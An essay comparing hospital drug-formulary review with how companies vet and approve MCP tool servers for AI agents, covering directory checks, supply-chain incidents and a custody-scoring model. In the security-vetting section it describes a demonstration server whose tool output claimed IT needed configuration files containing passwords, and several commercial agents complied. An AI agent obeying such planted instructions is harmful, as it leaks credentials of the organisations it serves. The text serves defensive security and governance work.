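The developer must also own or control the services that the connector reaches, but Anthropic does not require the technical proof of domain ownership that the official registry requires. A listing in one cannot replace a listing in the other, because the registry verifies who controls a name and Anthropic reviews the tools.

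Anthropic's "Verified" checkmark now covers less than it once did. An earlier version of *Connector verification* said that Anthropic had reviewed a Verified connector "for quality and security". Anthropic now says that it tests for quality and compatibility, and that verification "isn't a security audit". A company that wrote "Verified connectors only" into its rules under the old wording may be relying on a security review that Anthropic no longer promises.

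Anthropic's directory policy refers to initial and ongoing reviews, but under the terms that developers accept, Anthropic may test their software for vulnerabilities at any time but is "not obligated to monitor" it.

### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* sets out how a plugin with a tool server gets into the company's public directory:

1. The developer verifies an identity, as an individual or a business.
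2. The developer places a code from OpenAI on the server's web domain, which proves control of it.
3. OpenAI's software connects to the server, records its tools and reports any problems.
4. The developer supplies a test login, a video demonstration, five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not.
5. OpenAI reviews the submission, and the developer publishes the plugin after approval.

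OpenAI illustrates the test cases with a fictional service called Acme Notes. In one positive case, the user asks for notes about a product launch. In the negative cases, the user asks the plugin to transfer $100, delete all their notes, or show notes from a workspace they can't access.

Eight test cases chosen by the developer mostly establish that the plugin works as advertised. They would not expose a server that behaved well for the reviewer's account and badly for everyone else's. It isn't strange that the developer writes the tests, since drug companies also run the trials on which regulators judge their products. OpenAI writes in its *Remote MCP server review requirements* that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so a customer can't infer from approval how closely a person looked.

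Common reasons OpenAI rejects a tool include a server that reviewers can't reach, wrong results in the test cases, labels that don't match the tool's behavior, and returning personal data that the developer's privacy policy doesn't mention. The last check is useful for privacy, but it concerns the data that comes back to ChatGPT. Reviewers have a much harder time seeing what the developer stores or forwards on its own machines.

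OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* also exclude plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to another company's service. Developers may not hide operations behind a general-purpose tool, because reviewers need to see each operation separately. Plugins also may not collect or process payment card data, passwords or protected health information, so OpenAI's review of public plugins doesn't cover hospital tools that handle patient records.

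After publication, OpenAI scans the server daily and holds back new or altered tool definitions until they pass automated checks. But OpenAI keeps only the definition, and the developer can change the code behind it without waiting for a scan.

Some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, the company works with selected developers to review these plugins for quality, reliability and usefulness, but the badge does not replace a customer's own privacy, security or vendor review. However, OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, describe third-party apps as "not developed or verified by OpenAI", place the risk on the user, and do not oblige OpenAI to review them.

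### Microsoft, Google and an independent catalog

Microsoft certifies tool servers in several stages, which it says are meant to ensure security, reliability, compliance and responsible use of AI. Developers must test every tool themselves before submitting the server through Partner Center, which they also use for older kinds of connectors. They must also provide technical, legal and support information. Microsoft's aim is broader than what Anthropic and OpenAI claim for their badges, but a customer would still need to know which security tests Microsoft ran and on which version.

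Microsoft calls the connectors that partners build for Copilot "federated connectors". It validates each connector's description, supporting files and technical requirements, then plans a staged release. After Microsoft publishes a connector in its gallery, an administrator at each customer must still approve it before anyone there can use it. This process is the closest in form to the hospital arrangement, because an outside body clears the product and each institution then makes its own decision.

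Google has recently moved away from a central list. Its Cloud API Registry, which entered preview in December 2025, let customers look up MCP servers and tools and switch them on or off. That function ended on July 30, 2026, three months after Google announced its deprecation, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes*. Customers now get the MCP connection for a supported Google service when they enable the service itself. They are trusting Google, the tool's maker, and no separate party has screened the tool.

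Stacklok looks more closely at how developers build the software in its independent catalog, ToolHive. Its *Registry criteria* require servers to be open source, with publicly accessible code. Stacklok also considers whether a developer can prove that a package came from its published source, specifies exact versions of the outside code it uses, and publishes a list of its components. These criteria let a customer inspect the software and find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects it, but they don't guarantee that anyone has read the code. They also exclude closed services such as Google's Gmail server, so a company that admitted only ToolHive's entries would lack many tools its employees want.

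### Careless code and malicious code

Careless and malicious developers can cause the same leak, but different checks catch them. Errico and colleagues describe cases of both. In one, a bug in the MCP implementation of Asana, which makes software for managing work, exposed data across customers' accounts. An identity check would have found nothing wrong, because the publisher was who it claimed to be. A reviewer with a single test account and sample data would probably have missed the bug too, since finding it takes at least two customers' accounts and a deliberate attempt to reach one from the other.

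Another flaw was in `mcp-remote`, a package with more than 437,000 downloads. Its developer's carelessness let the operator of a malicious server run code on the machine of any user who connected to that server through the package. The high download count did not mean the package was safe, and a review of the server alone would not have covered the vulnerable software on the user's side.

The clearest malicious case involved Postmark, a service for sending email. Attackers published an unofficial Postmark server that silently sent them a blind copy of every message. The server would have passed a functional test, because the intended recipient still got the email. Correct labels would not have helped, since the tool was supposed to send messages. Ownership rules would exclude such a server if reviewers enforced them. OpenAI bans unofficial connectors, and Anthropic requires that a server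 call the developer's own services or ones it legitimately represents. Reading the code could also have revealed the extra recipient, unless the developer added it after the review.

The official registry's maintainers remove malware whatever the developer's intentions, even if it was published as a research demonstration. They don't remove carelessly written code, even if it would harm a customer just as much.

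A tool can also break a customer's rules even when its developer was neither careless nor malicious. The security company PromptArmor reviewed all 7,517 tools in the 487 connectors then in Claude's directory, looking for tools that might pass a request on to another AI service. This can happen when a developer offers its own product's AI features through a connector. PromptArmor found such tools in 189 connectors, or 39%.

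The 39% figure counts connectors with at least one tool that may call another AI service. It does not show that these connectors leak data or that their developers did anything wrong. Anthropic's listing rules restrict connectors that generate images, video or audio with AI, but they do not generally forbid a connector from using another model. The finding matters to a company that has approved only Anthropic to process its documents. If an employee asks Claude to summarize a contract and the connector sends the text to a second AI provider, the company may have broken a promise to its client even though every tool worked as described.

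### What a listing leaves to the organization

A directory cannot keep unapproved tools out of use the way the FDA can keep unapproved drugs off the market, because listing is optional. Anthropic notes that a user with a connector's web address can add it as a custom connector whether or not it is in the directory. Directory reviews also mostly examine whether a tool responds correctly and has an honest description, while drug trials measure benefits and harms in patients. Directory operators benefit from offering many tools, and they disclaim responsibility for third-party tools in ways that would make a drug approval worthless.

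A listing can still save a reviewer some work, provided the reviewer knows which questions it answers.

| Question | What a listing may provide | What the organization must still check |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the server? | Proof of control over an account or domain, from the official registry or OpenAI | Whether the publisher also runs the service that the tool reaches |
| Do the tools work? | Test results behind an Anthropic Verified label or an OpenAI approval | Whether they work with its own accounts and permissions |
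| Which tools change data? | Labels that Anthropic and OpenAI require to match the tools' behavior | The labels on any tool it plans to let run without confirmation |
| Is the code secure? | Open code and evidence of its origin, from ToolHive | The code itself, or the vendor's independent security audits |
| Where does the data go? | A privacy policy | Contracts, storage, subcontractors and other AI services |
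| Is it safe alongside other tools? | Nothing | Which private data, outside content and means of sending the agent would then have |

Whether a tool's access to data is acceptable often depends more on the organization than on the tool. Dartmouth tells its staff that every connector is a new flow of data that needs its own evaluation. Its security team has to verify that the vendor has suitable data-handling agreements, and a connector that could reach student records, health data or sensitive research creates legal obligations. A directory operator can't do this evaluation in advance because it doesn't know which records a customer will connect.

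How much checking a tool needs depends on what it will be able to do. Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, proposes a way to decide this for software that outsiders maintain. A reviewer scores the software's authority from 0 to 3, where 1 means it runs in a test setting without sensitive credentials and 3 means it can affect live systems, credentials or regulated work. The reviewer then uses the same scale to score how precisely the organization has identified the software, how well it controls how the software gets in, and how quickly it can revoke the software. Admitting the software directly is defensible only if each of these three scores is at least as high as the authority score.

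A package that a developer found in the official registry scores 1 for identity if the organization refers to it only by name, because its contents can change without anyone reviewing them. Fixing the version raises the score to 2, and adding a verified signature or similar proof of origin can raise it to 3. A score of 1 might be enough for an experiment on invented data, but it is two points too low for an agent that can change live customer records.

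Brandes cautions that the model fits poorly when an organization uses an outside service, such as Google's Gmail server, instead of installing software. The organization can still use the remedy Brandes suggests for gaps it can't close, which is to grant less authority. A company that can't establish what a remote server will run next month can allow only a few of that server's tools, as Metere's team did, or give its agents a separate mailbox with nothing confidential in it.

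## The request and the evidence file

Suppose a customer support team wants its AI agents to look up orders. Someone on the team has found an open-source tool server that connects agents to a database. The server's entry in the official registry shows who published it, but not whether the company needs it or whether something simpler would do. A hospital addresses such questions about a drug in two documents, a request from the person who wants it and a review by someone else.

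### The user asks, not the seller

Under the rule in Ciccarello and colleagues, the clinician applies for a drug, not the company. This doesn't prevent sales pitches, but the applicant has at least treated the patients and can describe someone the current drugs didn't help, rather than mostly describing the new drug as a sales representative would.

Approval processes for software differ in who supplies the first information. *A Control-Driven Framework for Secure SaaS Onboarding in Regulated Enterprises* (Thota and Dulam, 2026) proposes a process for vendor-hosted software that begins with a questionnaire from the business unit that wants the service. Microsoft says its vetting of tool servers for its own staff starts with the server's owner, who declares what the server does, which data it touches, how callers prove their identity and where it runs. The owner is well placed to provide these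 details, but they do not explain why anyone wants the server.

The support team could write a short but useful request. They might explain that a third of customers' messages are about where an order is, that staff now copy each order number into another screen, and that the agents need to see an order's status and delivery date. A reviewer could tell from this that the agents don't need to change orders or see payment details. The server's developer would more likely have listed everything the server can do.

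### What goes into a monograph

Under ASHP's 2021 guidelines, pharmacists, especially drug information specialists, have a large part in preparing the monograph. They review the evidence independently and write it up in the standard format. The guidelines replaced two documents from 2008 and do not seem to have been revised since.

Ciccarello and colleagues want the decision to be based mainly on the strongest evidence. That means randomized trials, in which chance determines who gets the drug, and meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. Observational studies, case reports and expert consensus can still be informative when good trials exist, and they matter more when none do. The hospital's prescribing and outcome records are also useful because they describe the patients it treats.

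Manufacturers also prepare dossiers on their drugs. Ciccarello and colleagues write that a committee should use these with "the utmost caution" because their objectivity is open to challenge. They don't recommend a ban, which seems right, since the manufacturer often has data that nobody else has. Reviewers should treat a tool vendor's security overview and customer stories similarly. They can use this material to learn where the vendor stores data, but should look elsewhere for evidence that the product works.

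Every review needs a financial evaluation, even if nobody has done a formal economic study. It covers the drug's price and the cost of giving it, monitoring patients and keeping them in the hospital longer. If a new drug is as safe and effective as one already on the list, the reviewer can simply compare total costs. Reviewers should use published economic studies with care and substitute local figures, because the studies' assumptions often don't hold at a particular hospital. Ciccarello and colleagues also consider it unreasonable to recommend a worse drug just to save money.

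The monograph can end with a recommendation. The reviewer considers whether to accept or reject the drug, and whether the hospital should restrict it, train staff or write a new policy for it.

### Four kinds of review

Not every decision needs a full monograph. Appendix B of the guidelines describes four kinds of review:

- A new drug monograph is a thorough evaluation of a newly approved drug, sometimes with a one-page summary. A shorter version will do if the committee or its experts agree that the drug is therapeutically equivalent to something already on the formulary.
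- An addendum updates an earlier monograph when new data or a new competitor casts doubt on the old decision. The committee can set a date for this when it first considers the drug.
- A therapeutic class review compares all the drugs of one type, including those not on the formulary. Committees conduct these reviews at regular intervals, and may then remove equivalent drugs or change restrictions.
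- An expedited review deals with urgent cases under criteria that the committee has set in advance. Examples are the first drug for a disease that had no treatment and a serious new safety concern about a drug in use.

Companies describe vetting agent tools one server at a time and repeating the review when a server changes. They describe nothing like a class review, which would compare all the tools of one kind. A company that compared all its document search tools might find that four do the same job and that its agents use only one. Separate reviews would not reveal this, because each server could be sound on its own.

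### The 48 questions

A standard format does not ensure that anyone asks good questions. *A Prescription for Improving Drug Formulary Decision Making* (Schiff, Galanter and colleagues, 2012) presents a checklist of 48 questions in six domains. Schiff, Galanter and colleagues had chaired or served on several US formulary committees, and saw the quality of debate vary enormously from drug to drug and meeting to meeting. Agendas were too full, and discussions were often subjective and incomplete. Over two years, they collected the questions that kept coming up at two public teaching hospitals and refined them into the checklist. The group included physicians, pharmacists, economists and a former drug sales representative.

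The first domain is need. Committee members consider how common and serious the condition is among their own patients, what is wrong with the existing treatments, and whether something other than a drug would work. They also ask whether every setting named in the request needs the drug, since it may be useful in the hospital but unnecessary in its outpatient clinics.

To judge efficacy, members check the quality of the trials and whether the patients in them resemble the hospital's. They check whether a trial measured something that matters to patients, such as strokes, or only a substitute, such as cholesterol. They also look for signs that the drug's advocates have shared only the favorable studies, or that the manufacturer designed the scale on which its drug did well. The most demanding question is how much benefit the drug adds beyond the hospital's present treatments, which is called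 its "marginal efficacy".

To judge safety, the committee looks at confusing names, difficult preparation and early warnings from similar drugs. It also considers how long the drug has been in use, because many adverse effects appear only after five to ten years. If patients on the drug need monitoring, members estimate how likely busy clinicians are to do it properly, and they give less credit to a safeguard that works only when everyone follows the instructions.

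Misuse is a separate domain because a drug that is safe for the right patient can still do harm once many people want it. Intensive marketing, unrealistic demand from patients and a condition that is hard to diagnose make overuse more likely. So does "off-label" use, prescribing a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved. The hospital's experience with similar drugs can show whether the risk of misuse is realistic.

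Ten questions are about cost, including how much it would cost to move patients from their current drug, how likely it is that a cheap generic will soon arrive, and whether the seller might raise the price after the hospital has switched.

The last domain is the quality of the decision. Members check who supplied the information, whether an independent monograph exists, whether they have consulted the right specialists, and whether anyone has a conflict of interest. They also consider whether to wait for an ongoing trial and which restrictions they could enforce without too much administrative work.

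No committee could get through all these questions in an ordinary meeting. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a pharmacist answer many of them beforehand while preparing the monograph. Some questions, particularly those that compare one drug with another, have no good answer because nobody has done the studies. Schiff and colleagues see some value even in these, because the committee learns from them where it should be cautious.

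### Who has to prove what

Schiff and colleagues argue that a committee should keep out even a licensed drug unless the people who want it show that it is safer, more effective or otherwise better than the alternatives. Without that evidence, they argue, a hospital should not pay for an expensive new drug or expose patients to its poorly understood risks.

One objection is that this is biased against newer drugs and their manufacturers, because new drugs have short records and many older ones reached the formulary before anyone used such a checklist. Schiff and colleagues reply that whoever develops and markets a drug has an ethical and legal duty to produce evidence about it, so the burden belongs with them. They add that manufacturers should welcome clear and consistent standards.

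They concede that doctors underuse some good drugs, but point out that many of these are generics already on the formulary. They want the committee to counter the pressure to prescribe more that comes from advertising, patients' demands and lack of time. This is a fair answer on who should produce the evidence, but it is less convincing on how much to require, because a drug for a rare disease could be a real improvement and still lack a trial large enough to prove it.

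The legal part of their reply does not apply to agent tools, since no regulator makes a vendor prove that a tool works before selling it. The argument about outside pressure does apply, because vendors want adoption and connecting a server can take one click. Proof is also much easier to get for many tools. A drug trial can take years, but the support team could run its agents on fifty old customer messages, with and without the database server, in an afternoon. Requiring evidence therefore disadvantages a new tool less than a new drug.

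It is not known whether the checklist improves decisions. Schiff and colleagues did not test its effects on committees' choices or patients' health. They report that two hospitals found it useful, but they had developed it at those hospitals. The Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy added an earlier version to the template that insurers and similar organizations use to request information from manufacturers, which at least shows that other professionals thought it sensible. Schiff and colleagues list several questions for further study, including whether the checklist takes too much staff time, antagonizes clinicians, or keeps out drugs that later prove highly valuable.

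### The same six domains for a tool

Schiff and colleagues wrote only about drugs. The following adaptation to agent tools is made here and has no testing behind it at all.

| Domain | Questions about an agent tool |
|---|---|
| Need | Which task can't our agents do now, and how often does it come up? Would a tool already in the catalog, a simple script or a person do it well enough? |
| Efficacy | Do agents complete more of our own tasks correctly with the tool than without it? Who ran any published test, and on which model? |
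| Safety | What can the tool read, change and send? What could an attacker do with it and the agents' other tools together? Will people actually read the confirmation requests? |
| Misuse | What else will staff and agents use it for once they have it? Does its description encourage the model to call it unnecessarily? |
| Cost | What will we spend on fees, extra model usage, review and upkeep? How hard would it be to switch to something else? |
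| Quality of the decision | Who supplied the evidence, and who checked it? Does anyone involved have a tie to the vendor? Would a limited trial settle an open question? |

The efficacy questions matter because experiments in 2025 did not always find that agents did better with more tools. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) compared six language models with and without MCP tools, and their performance was 9.5% lower on average with the tools. The decline was 1.4% on knowledge questions, 10.2% on reasoning and 17.0% on writing code.

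Agents did better with tools that suited the task. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), agents given exactly the tools each task required scored 13.79 percentage points higher on average than agents using a text-based web browser. Without this hand-picked set, their scores fell by 8.4 points. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that adding MCP tools made most models more accurate and let them finish in fewer steps.

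All three experiments used models much weaker than current ones, so the exact figures are out of date, but the contrast between their results is still informative. Whether tools helped depended heavily on the task and on whether the agent had the right tools, so a company will learn more from a small test on its own work than from a vendor's benchmark.

A tool can also take up space in the model's prompt when no agent calls it, because applications commonly include the descriptions of all enabled tools. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that the prompt grows roughly in proportion to the number of enabled tools. According to Errico and colleagues, GitHub's official server had more than 90 tools, which together took up over 46,000 tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

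Long lists of tools also made it harder for models to choose the right one. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested how often three small models found the right tool for a request. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 98.4% of the time with 10 tools and 88.2% with 100, and the other two declined by similar amounts. These were inexpensive models from an earlier generation, and the best current ones may lose much less. Even so, the result is a practical reason to ask whether an agent needs each tool, because extra tools can make it harder for the agent to find the right one.

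### What security vetting covers

Errico and colleagues recommend that a company keep a private registry of approved servers and vet each server before adding it:

1. Reviewers examine the code for security flaws, both by hand and with software.
2. They analyze the outside packages that the server depends on and list its components.
3. They scan for malware and for secrets, such as passwords left in the code.
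4. They check the server against the company's security policies.
5. They check its license, its handling of data and the vendor's terms.
6. The company fixes the approved version and repeats the whole process for every update.

The last step would have helped against the unofficial Postmark server, which had about 1,500 downloads a week when an update in September 2025 added the hidden copying. A company that kept to its approved version would have been safe at least until someone reviewed the update.

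Reviewers can't inspect the code of a server that runs on someone else's machines. Errico and colleagues built such a server to demonstrate the danger. One of its tools returned software documentation, as advertised. Another accepted feedback and returned a thank-you message with a claim that the company's IT team required the full contents of its configuration files, which often contain passwords. Several commercial agents complied.

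Microsoft's process includes tests that could catch this. Its staff connect to a server as an agent would, compare the tools it offers with those its owner declared, and probe for planted instructions. They also confirm that the agent asks before it does anything destructive. A server enters the catalog only after security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews, and someone must be on call for it. Other guidance covers much of the same material, including *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security.

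Security is therefore well covered, but none of the six steps requires anyone to show that agents need the server, compare it with a tool the company already has, or measure whether it improves the work. The checks Microsoft describes leave out the same questions, although its catalog helps teams find and reuse approved servers. Security staff can reasonably leave it to others to judge whether a support team needs order data, but if nobody does, a harmless but useless tool will be approved.

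Errico and colleagues give only thin evidence of benefit. They write that organizations report saving 50–70% of the time spent on routine tasks, and cite a post about the adoption of MCP at Block, a payments company. A pharmacist reading a claim like this in a drug company's dossier would want to know which tasks it covered, who measured the time, and what the comparison was.

Errico and colleagues weigh alternatives when they discuss databases. The official server from Snowflake, a company that stores data for other businesses, has a tool called `execute_sql` that runs any query the agent writes. The agent may write a different query each time someone asks the same question, so the answers can vary and some may be wrong. Errico and colleagues prefer narrow tools such as `get_revenue_for_month`, which accepts a month and a year and runs a query that the company's data team has already reviewed.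 Their argument is as much about getting correct, consistent answers as about security. A similar tool for the support team would accept an order number and return the status and delivery date.

### Refusing a database server, then admitting it

The support team's server also makes a good test case for the custody model that Brandes proposes, which weighs the authority of installed software against three kinds of control: identity, route of entry and revocation. The scales for the last two are roughly as follows:

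| Score | Route of entry | Revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Directly from the public internet | Nobody knows where the software is in use |
| 1 | A developer downloads it after limited or informal checks | Staff remove it by hand from the places they know about |
| 2 | It comes through an internal mirror or approved catalog | The company can block or replace it centrally |
| 3 | It can enter only through an enforced process with scanning, approval and logs | The company can also find every use, quickly stop it, change exposed credentials and document the removal |

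With A for authority, I for identity, G for the route of entry and R for revocation, the rule for direct admission is

min(I, G, R) ≥ A

The lowest of the three control scores therefore decides the result. Brandes uses the minimum instead of an average because one kind of control can't make up for another. For example, an exact, signed version doesn't help much after an attack if nobody knows which machines are running it.

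In the first version of the invented request, the server would connect to the live order database with an account that can read and change every table. Authority is 3 because the software could alter a production system. Identity is also 3 because the company has pinned the version and verified its signature. The server comes through an internal mirror and the security team can block it centrally, so each of the other scores is 2. The company refuses the request because the lowest control score, 2, is below the authority score.

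It could try to raise both of the weaker scores to 3. That would require closing every other route into the company and building a fast, documented way to remove the software and replace its credentials. This is a lot of work for a tool that looks up delivery dates.

Reducing the server's authority is easier. The company makes a copy of the order table that contains only order numbers, statuses and delivery dates, and refreshes it every hour. The server gets an account that can read only this copy, and the server runs in an isolated environment with no other credentials. It still reaches an internal system, so its authority is 2. The lowest control score is also 2, so the company can admit the server.

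The software is the same in both decisions. The agents can no longer correct an address or cancel an order, but the support team never asked for that. The smaller grant was possible because the team stated clearly what it needed. If the company had no central way to block the server, revocation would score only 1 and even the reduced version would fail. The team could then try the server on a test machine with invented orders, where its authority would score 1.

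Brandes gives a similar spread of scores for tool servers. A server that can write to code repositories or cloud systems might score 3 for authority and only 1 for each kind of control, so the model predicts that a closely scrutinized company would put it behind a vendor's gateway or managed catalog. A read-only server on a local machine may score only 1 for authority and need at most light guidance.

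The authority scale measures what software can change better than it measures what software can reveal. A read-only account for the full customer table might also score 2, but a leak of that table could be far worse than a few altered orders. The score also leaves out the agent's other tools. The safety questions in the evidence file therefore still need answers after the software has passed.

The model is also untested. Brandes published a plan for a pilot study of 40 to 60 cases, but had not scored any of them when registering it. Two reviewers may well disagree about whether a given control should score 1 or 2, and the plan includes measuring how often they do. The study would mainly test whether organizations behave as the model predicts, so even a good result would not establish that following the rule prevents attacks.

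### When the vendor runs the server

If the support team had asked for a vendor-run server, which the custody model does not cover, Thota and Dulam's process would fit better. Its questionnaire covers the sensitivity and volume of the data, the countries where the vendor keeps it, the use of subcontractors and how long it would take to replace the vendor. The answers place the request in one of five risk tiers, which determine how closely the company examines the vendor. The time needed to replace the vendor indicates how hard it would be to leave, but not whether another product would be better.

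The company then assesses the vendor before signing a contract. It reads outside auditors' reports, security certificates and summaries of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. It also checks how soon the vendor must report a breach and what happens to the data when the contract ends. Much of this material comes from the vendor or from auditors it has hired, so the advice about manufacturers' dossiers applies here too.

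The evidence file for a hosted tool server has to describe the company's own settings as well as the vendor's security, because a company can use an approved vendor's service unsafely. Thota and Dulam illustrate this with the theft of about 560 million Ticketmaster customer records from the company's Snowflake account in 2024. Investigators found no flaw in Snowflake's platform. The attackers used stolen passwords, some valid since 2020, to log in to accounts that did not require a second proof of identity. More than 165 Snowflake customers were affected. Customers were responsible for requiring that second proof, and no audit of Snowflake would have shown whether Ticketmaster had done so.

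## Who decides, how fast, and how exceptions are granted

Once the support team's evidence file is complete, someone has to accept or refuse the order-lookup server. In a hospital, the formulary committee makes similar decisions about drugs, under written rules on who sits on it and how its members vote. Companies vary much more in how they approve tools. A tool may go through three separate reviews, need only one administrator's approval, or reach an agent because an employee connected it and nobody noticed.

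### How a hospital sets up its committee

Ciccarello and colleagues want the medical staff's bylaws to set out the committee's authority. Specialists in medication safety or record software and advisers who speak for patients and families can join the voting members as supporting members. When hospitals merge into a larger system, each site needs a fair share of the votes.

The rest of the setup is mostly ordinary committee procedure: a charter, attendance records, term limits, a quorum (the minimum number of members for a valid meeting), and a rule on whether members may delegate their votes. Ciccarello and colleagues also recommend roll-call votes, in which members vote one by one, and a way to appeal decisions. Expert subcommittees, for example on cancer drugs or children's medicines, give advice and help explain changes to prescribers. The committee answers to the medical staff's leadership,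 which has final approval of its policies.

The *UCSF Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter* describes how UCSF Health, a large academic hospital system in San Francisco, applies this. Any UCSF clinician may request a drug. The committee makes recommendations to the Executive Medical Board, which appoints its 15 voting members for two years. It has eight subcommittees reporting to it and meets monthly for 85 minutes. Members must attend at least two-thirds of the meetings.

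The charter lets a few people decide requests. The chair and secretary can decline to put a request before the committee, for example because the clinical evidence is insufficient, and the charter has no appeal procedure. A quorum and the approval of a motion each require only one-third of the committee, so five votes out of 15 could add a drug. By contrast, the Washington State Health Care Authority requires a majority vote with at least six members present.

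Washington's committee records its meetings and holds them under the state's open-meetings law, while UCSF keeps its minutes confidential and protected from legal discovery. Confidentiality may make it easier to criticize a colleague's request, but it makes it harder for others to learn why the committee refused. For tools, a company could publish each decision with its main reasons and restrict access to the details of any security flaw.

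Much of the committee's business needs no debate. The chair and a staff member called the formulary coordinator put routine items on a consent agenda, which the committee approves without discussing each one. They can also send urgent items that need no deliberation to an electronic vote. The committee has 15 voters but depends heavily on the coordinator to keep the process moving. The coordinator helps set the agenda, distributes the evidence, follows up on open questions and tells the rest of the hospital what the committee decided.

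### How committees behave

For *Formulary Management Activities and Practice Implications* (2020), Matlala, Gous and colleagues observed 26 meetings of 13 public-sector committees in the South African province of Gauteng in 2013 and 2014. Typically, the chair or secretary introduced a request, the clinician who had made it presented the case if they were there, and members asked questions before deciding.

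The quality of the evidence depended on the hospital. At a large specialist hospital, a clinician supported a request for a lymphoma drug with survival rates from trials. At district hospitals, discussion was more often about which listed drugs to stock, and a pharmacist might compare the prices of two packets of tablets. Some decisions were careful. One committee approved a glaucoma drug for 20 patients a year and suggested that the doctors report back on their progress. At another meeting, members turned down a treatment for severe pneumonia after a reviewer found no paper that clearly showed fewer deaths.

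Committees mostly did not use the standard application forms that provincial guidelines required. Staff usually made only a spoken case for removing a drug, and Matlala and colleagues worried that later reviewers would not know the reasons. One member complained that the committee looked only at a drug's price and needed a health economist to work out what the drug might save elsewhere.

When a drug was very expensive, a committee might confirm that there was a medical reason to use it and leave the decision to buy it to the hospital's chief executive. This division of labor is sensible because clinicians can judge the benefit and a manager has to find the money. Similarly, a tool reviewer could report that a server is safe and useful without deciding whether it is worth the subscription fee.

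*Selection of medicines in Chilean public hospitals* (Collao, Smith and Barber, 2013) shows that a committee can have little influence. It draws on interviews with staff at seven large hospitals in 2008. Each hospital's committee had been running for at least five years, and its members thought well of it. But they did not feel able to challenge a specialist from another field, so they talked mainly about cost. Applicants' evidence was often weak, and some pharmacists said that doctors had simply written "because I need it" on the form.

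Only 16 of the 41 clinicians interviewed knew of a policy that involved the committee, and the others thought they should ask the pharmacy to add a drug to the list. The committees also placed almost no restrictions on a drug once they had listed it. The findings may make Chile's hospitals look better than they are, because seven of the 14 invited declined to take part and Collao and colleagues suspected that less active committees were underrepresented.

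A tool committee could easily repeat the Chilean pattern. Managers who can't assess a security engineer's report may either accept whatever the engineer recommends or spend the meeting on license fees. Collao and colleagues recommend training members to judge evidence outside their own specialty. The engineer can help by writing findings that other people can question. For example, a sales manager may defer to the engineer on "the server runs with excessive privileges" but can discuss "the server can read every customer's home address, and the team needs only delivery dates".

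### Deadlines for the gatekeeper

At UCSF, requests must arrive at least two weeks before a meeting, and members then get at least three days to vote electronically on the final recommendation. The fastest ordinary decision therefore takes 17 days. A request that misses the cutoff by one day takes 44 or 51 days, depending on whether the following meeting is four or five weeks later. These times apply only if the agenda has room, and they exclude the time to write the monograph. The charter sets no deadline for the committee's decision.

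Medicare sets deadlines for the private insurers that run its prescription drug plans. The *Part D Benefits Manual Chapter 6* (2016), from CMS, the federal agency that administers Medicare, requires each plan that uses a formulary (a list of covered drugs) to have a formulary committee. Most of the committee's members must be practicing physicians or pharmacists, a rule also found in the regulation reproduced by FindLaw. At least one physician and one pharmacist must be experts in caring for elderly or disabled people, and at least one of each must be free of conflicts of interest. The committee must meet at least quarterly and record its decisions in writing.

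When a new drug comes onto the market, the committee must make a reasonable effort to review it within 90 days, and must decide within 180 days or give a clinical justification for the delay. The rule is stricter for six protected classes, which include drugs for cancer, HIV, depression and psychosis, because interrupting treatment could be dangerous for patients who take them. A new drug in one of these classes gets an expedited 90-day review, at the end of which the plan must add it.

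For most drugs, a committee that misses the deadline must explain why, but a drug in the protected classes is admitted automatically. Automatic admission is tolerable there because the FDA has already approved the drug. It would be reckless for most agent tools, since servers that nobody had examined would be admitted whenever the security team had a backlog. Requiring an explanation and passing the late request to someone more senior would put pressure on the reviewers without that risk. The deadlines would also have to be much shorter, because a server's developer may release several new versions within 90 days.

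Under the manual, the committee's recommendations on which drugs to list bind the insurer, but its recommendations on prior authorization, quantity limits and similar restrictions are only advisory. Companies would also benefit from deciding, before the first dispute, whether a sales director who badly wants a tool can overrule the people who refused it.

### Exceptions and what to learn from them

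No list covers everyone's needs, so Ciccarello and colleagues want every formulary to have an exception process that gives patients timely access to an unlisted drug they need. Their suggested criteria include an allergy to the listed alternative, failed treatment with it, and a condition no listed drug can treat. Unlisted drugs that are risky, expensive or hard to prepare may need their own guidelines.

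Exceptions can be decided much faster than additions to the list because each concerns one patient. According to CMS, a Medicare plan must give notice of its decision within 72 hours of receiving the prescriber's supporting statement, or within 24 hours for an expedited request. At UCSF, the committee's chair or a designee can approve an unlisted drug without waiting for a meeting. UCSF also treats a restricted drug as unlisted if a clinician wants it for a use outside the approved criteria.

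In Chile, exceptions had become the usual way to get an unlisted drug. A doctor could send a form to the hospital's medical sub-director, who rarely refused, and the drug arrived within about a day. The chief pharmacist of one hospital counted eight applications to the committee in 2007 and more than 2,000 of these exceptional purchases. One pharmacist preferred exceptions for expensive drugs, because any doctor could prescribe a listed drug and the hospital couldn't afford that.

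Ciccarello and colleagues want the exception process to produce records that let the committee spot trends. The Chilean hospitals noticed repeated requests for a drug, but their committees added such drugs to the list without discussing the evidence, to save themselves the paperwork. Repeated requests are a good reason to start a review because they show that people want something the list lacks, but they don't show that the drug works better than what the hospital already has.

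Written criteria don't guarantee equal treatment either. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs its hospitals under a single national formulary, with national criteria for using many unlisted drugs. *Variation in Formulary Management Practices Within the Department of Veterans Affairs* (Radomski, Good and colleagues, 2016) compared practice at 107 medical centers, using a 2011 survey of pharmacists and physicians on the hospitals' formulary committees. All but one of the centers reported routinely using the national criteria.

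Yet the same request could be much harder to make at some centers than at others. The unlisted diabetes drug pioglitazone appeared on the ordering screen at 58 centers, while doctors elsewhere could not order it in the normal way. At eight centers, doctors approved their own requests for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin using only a form or checkbox, while other centers required a formal consultation. Where no national criteria existed, only 31 centers said they always wrote their own.

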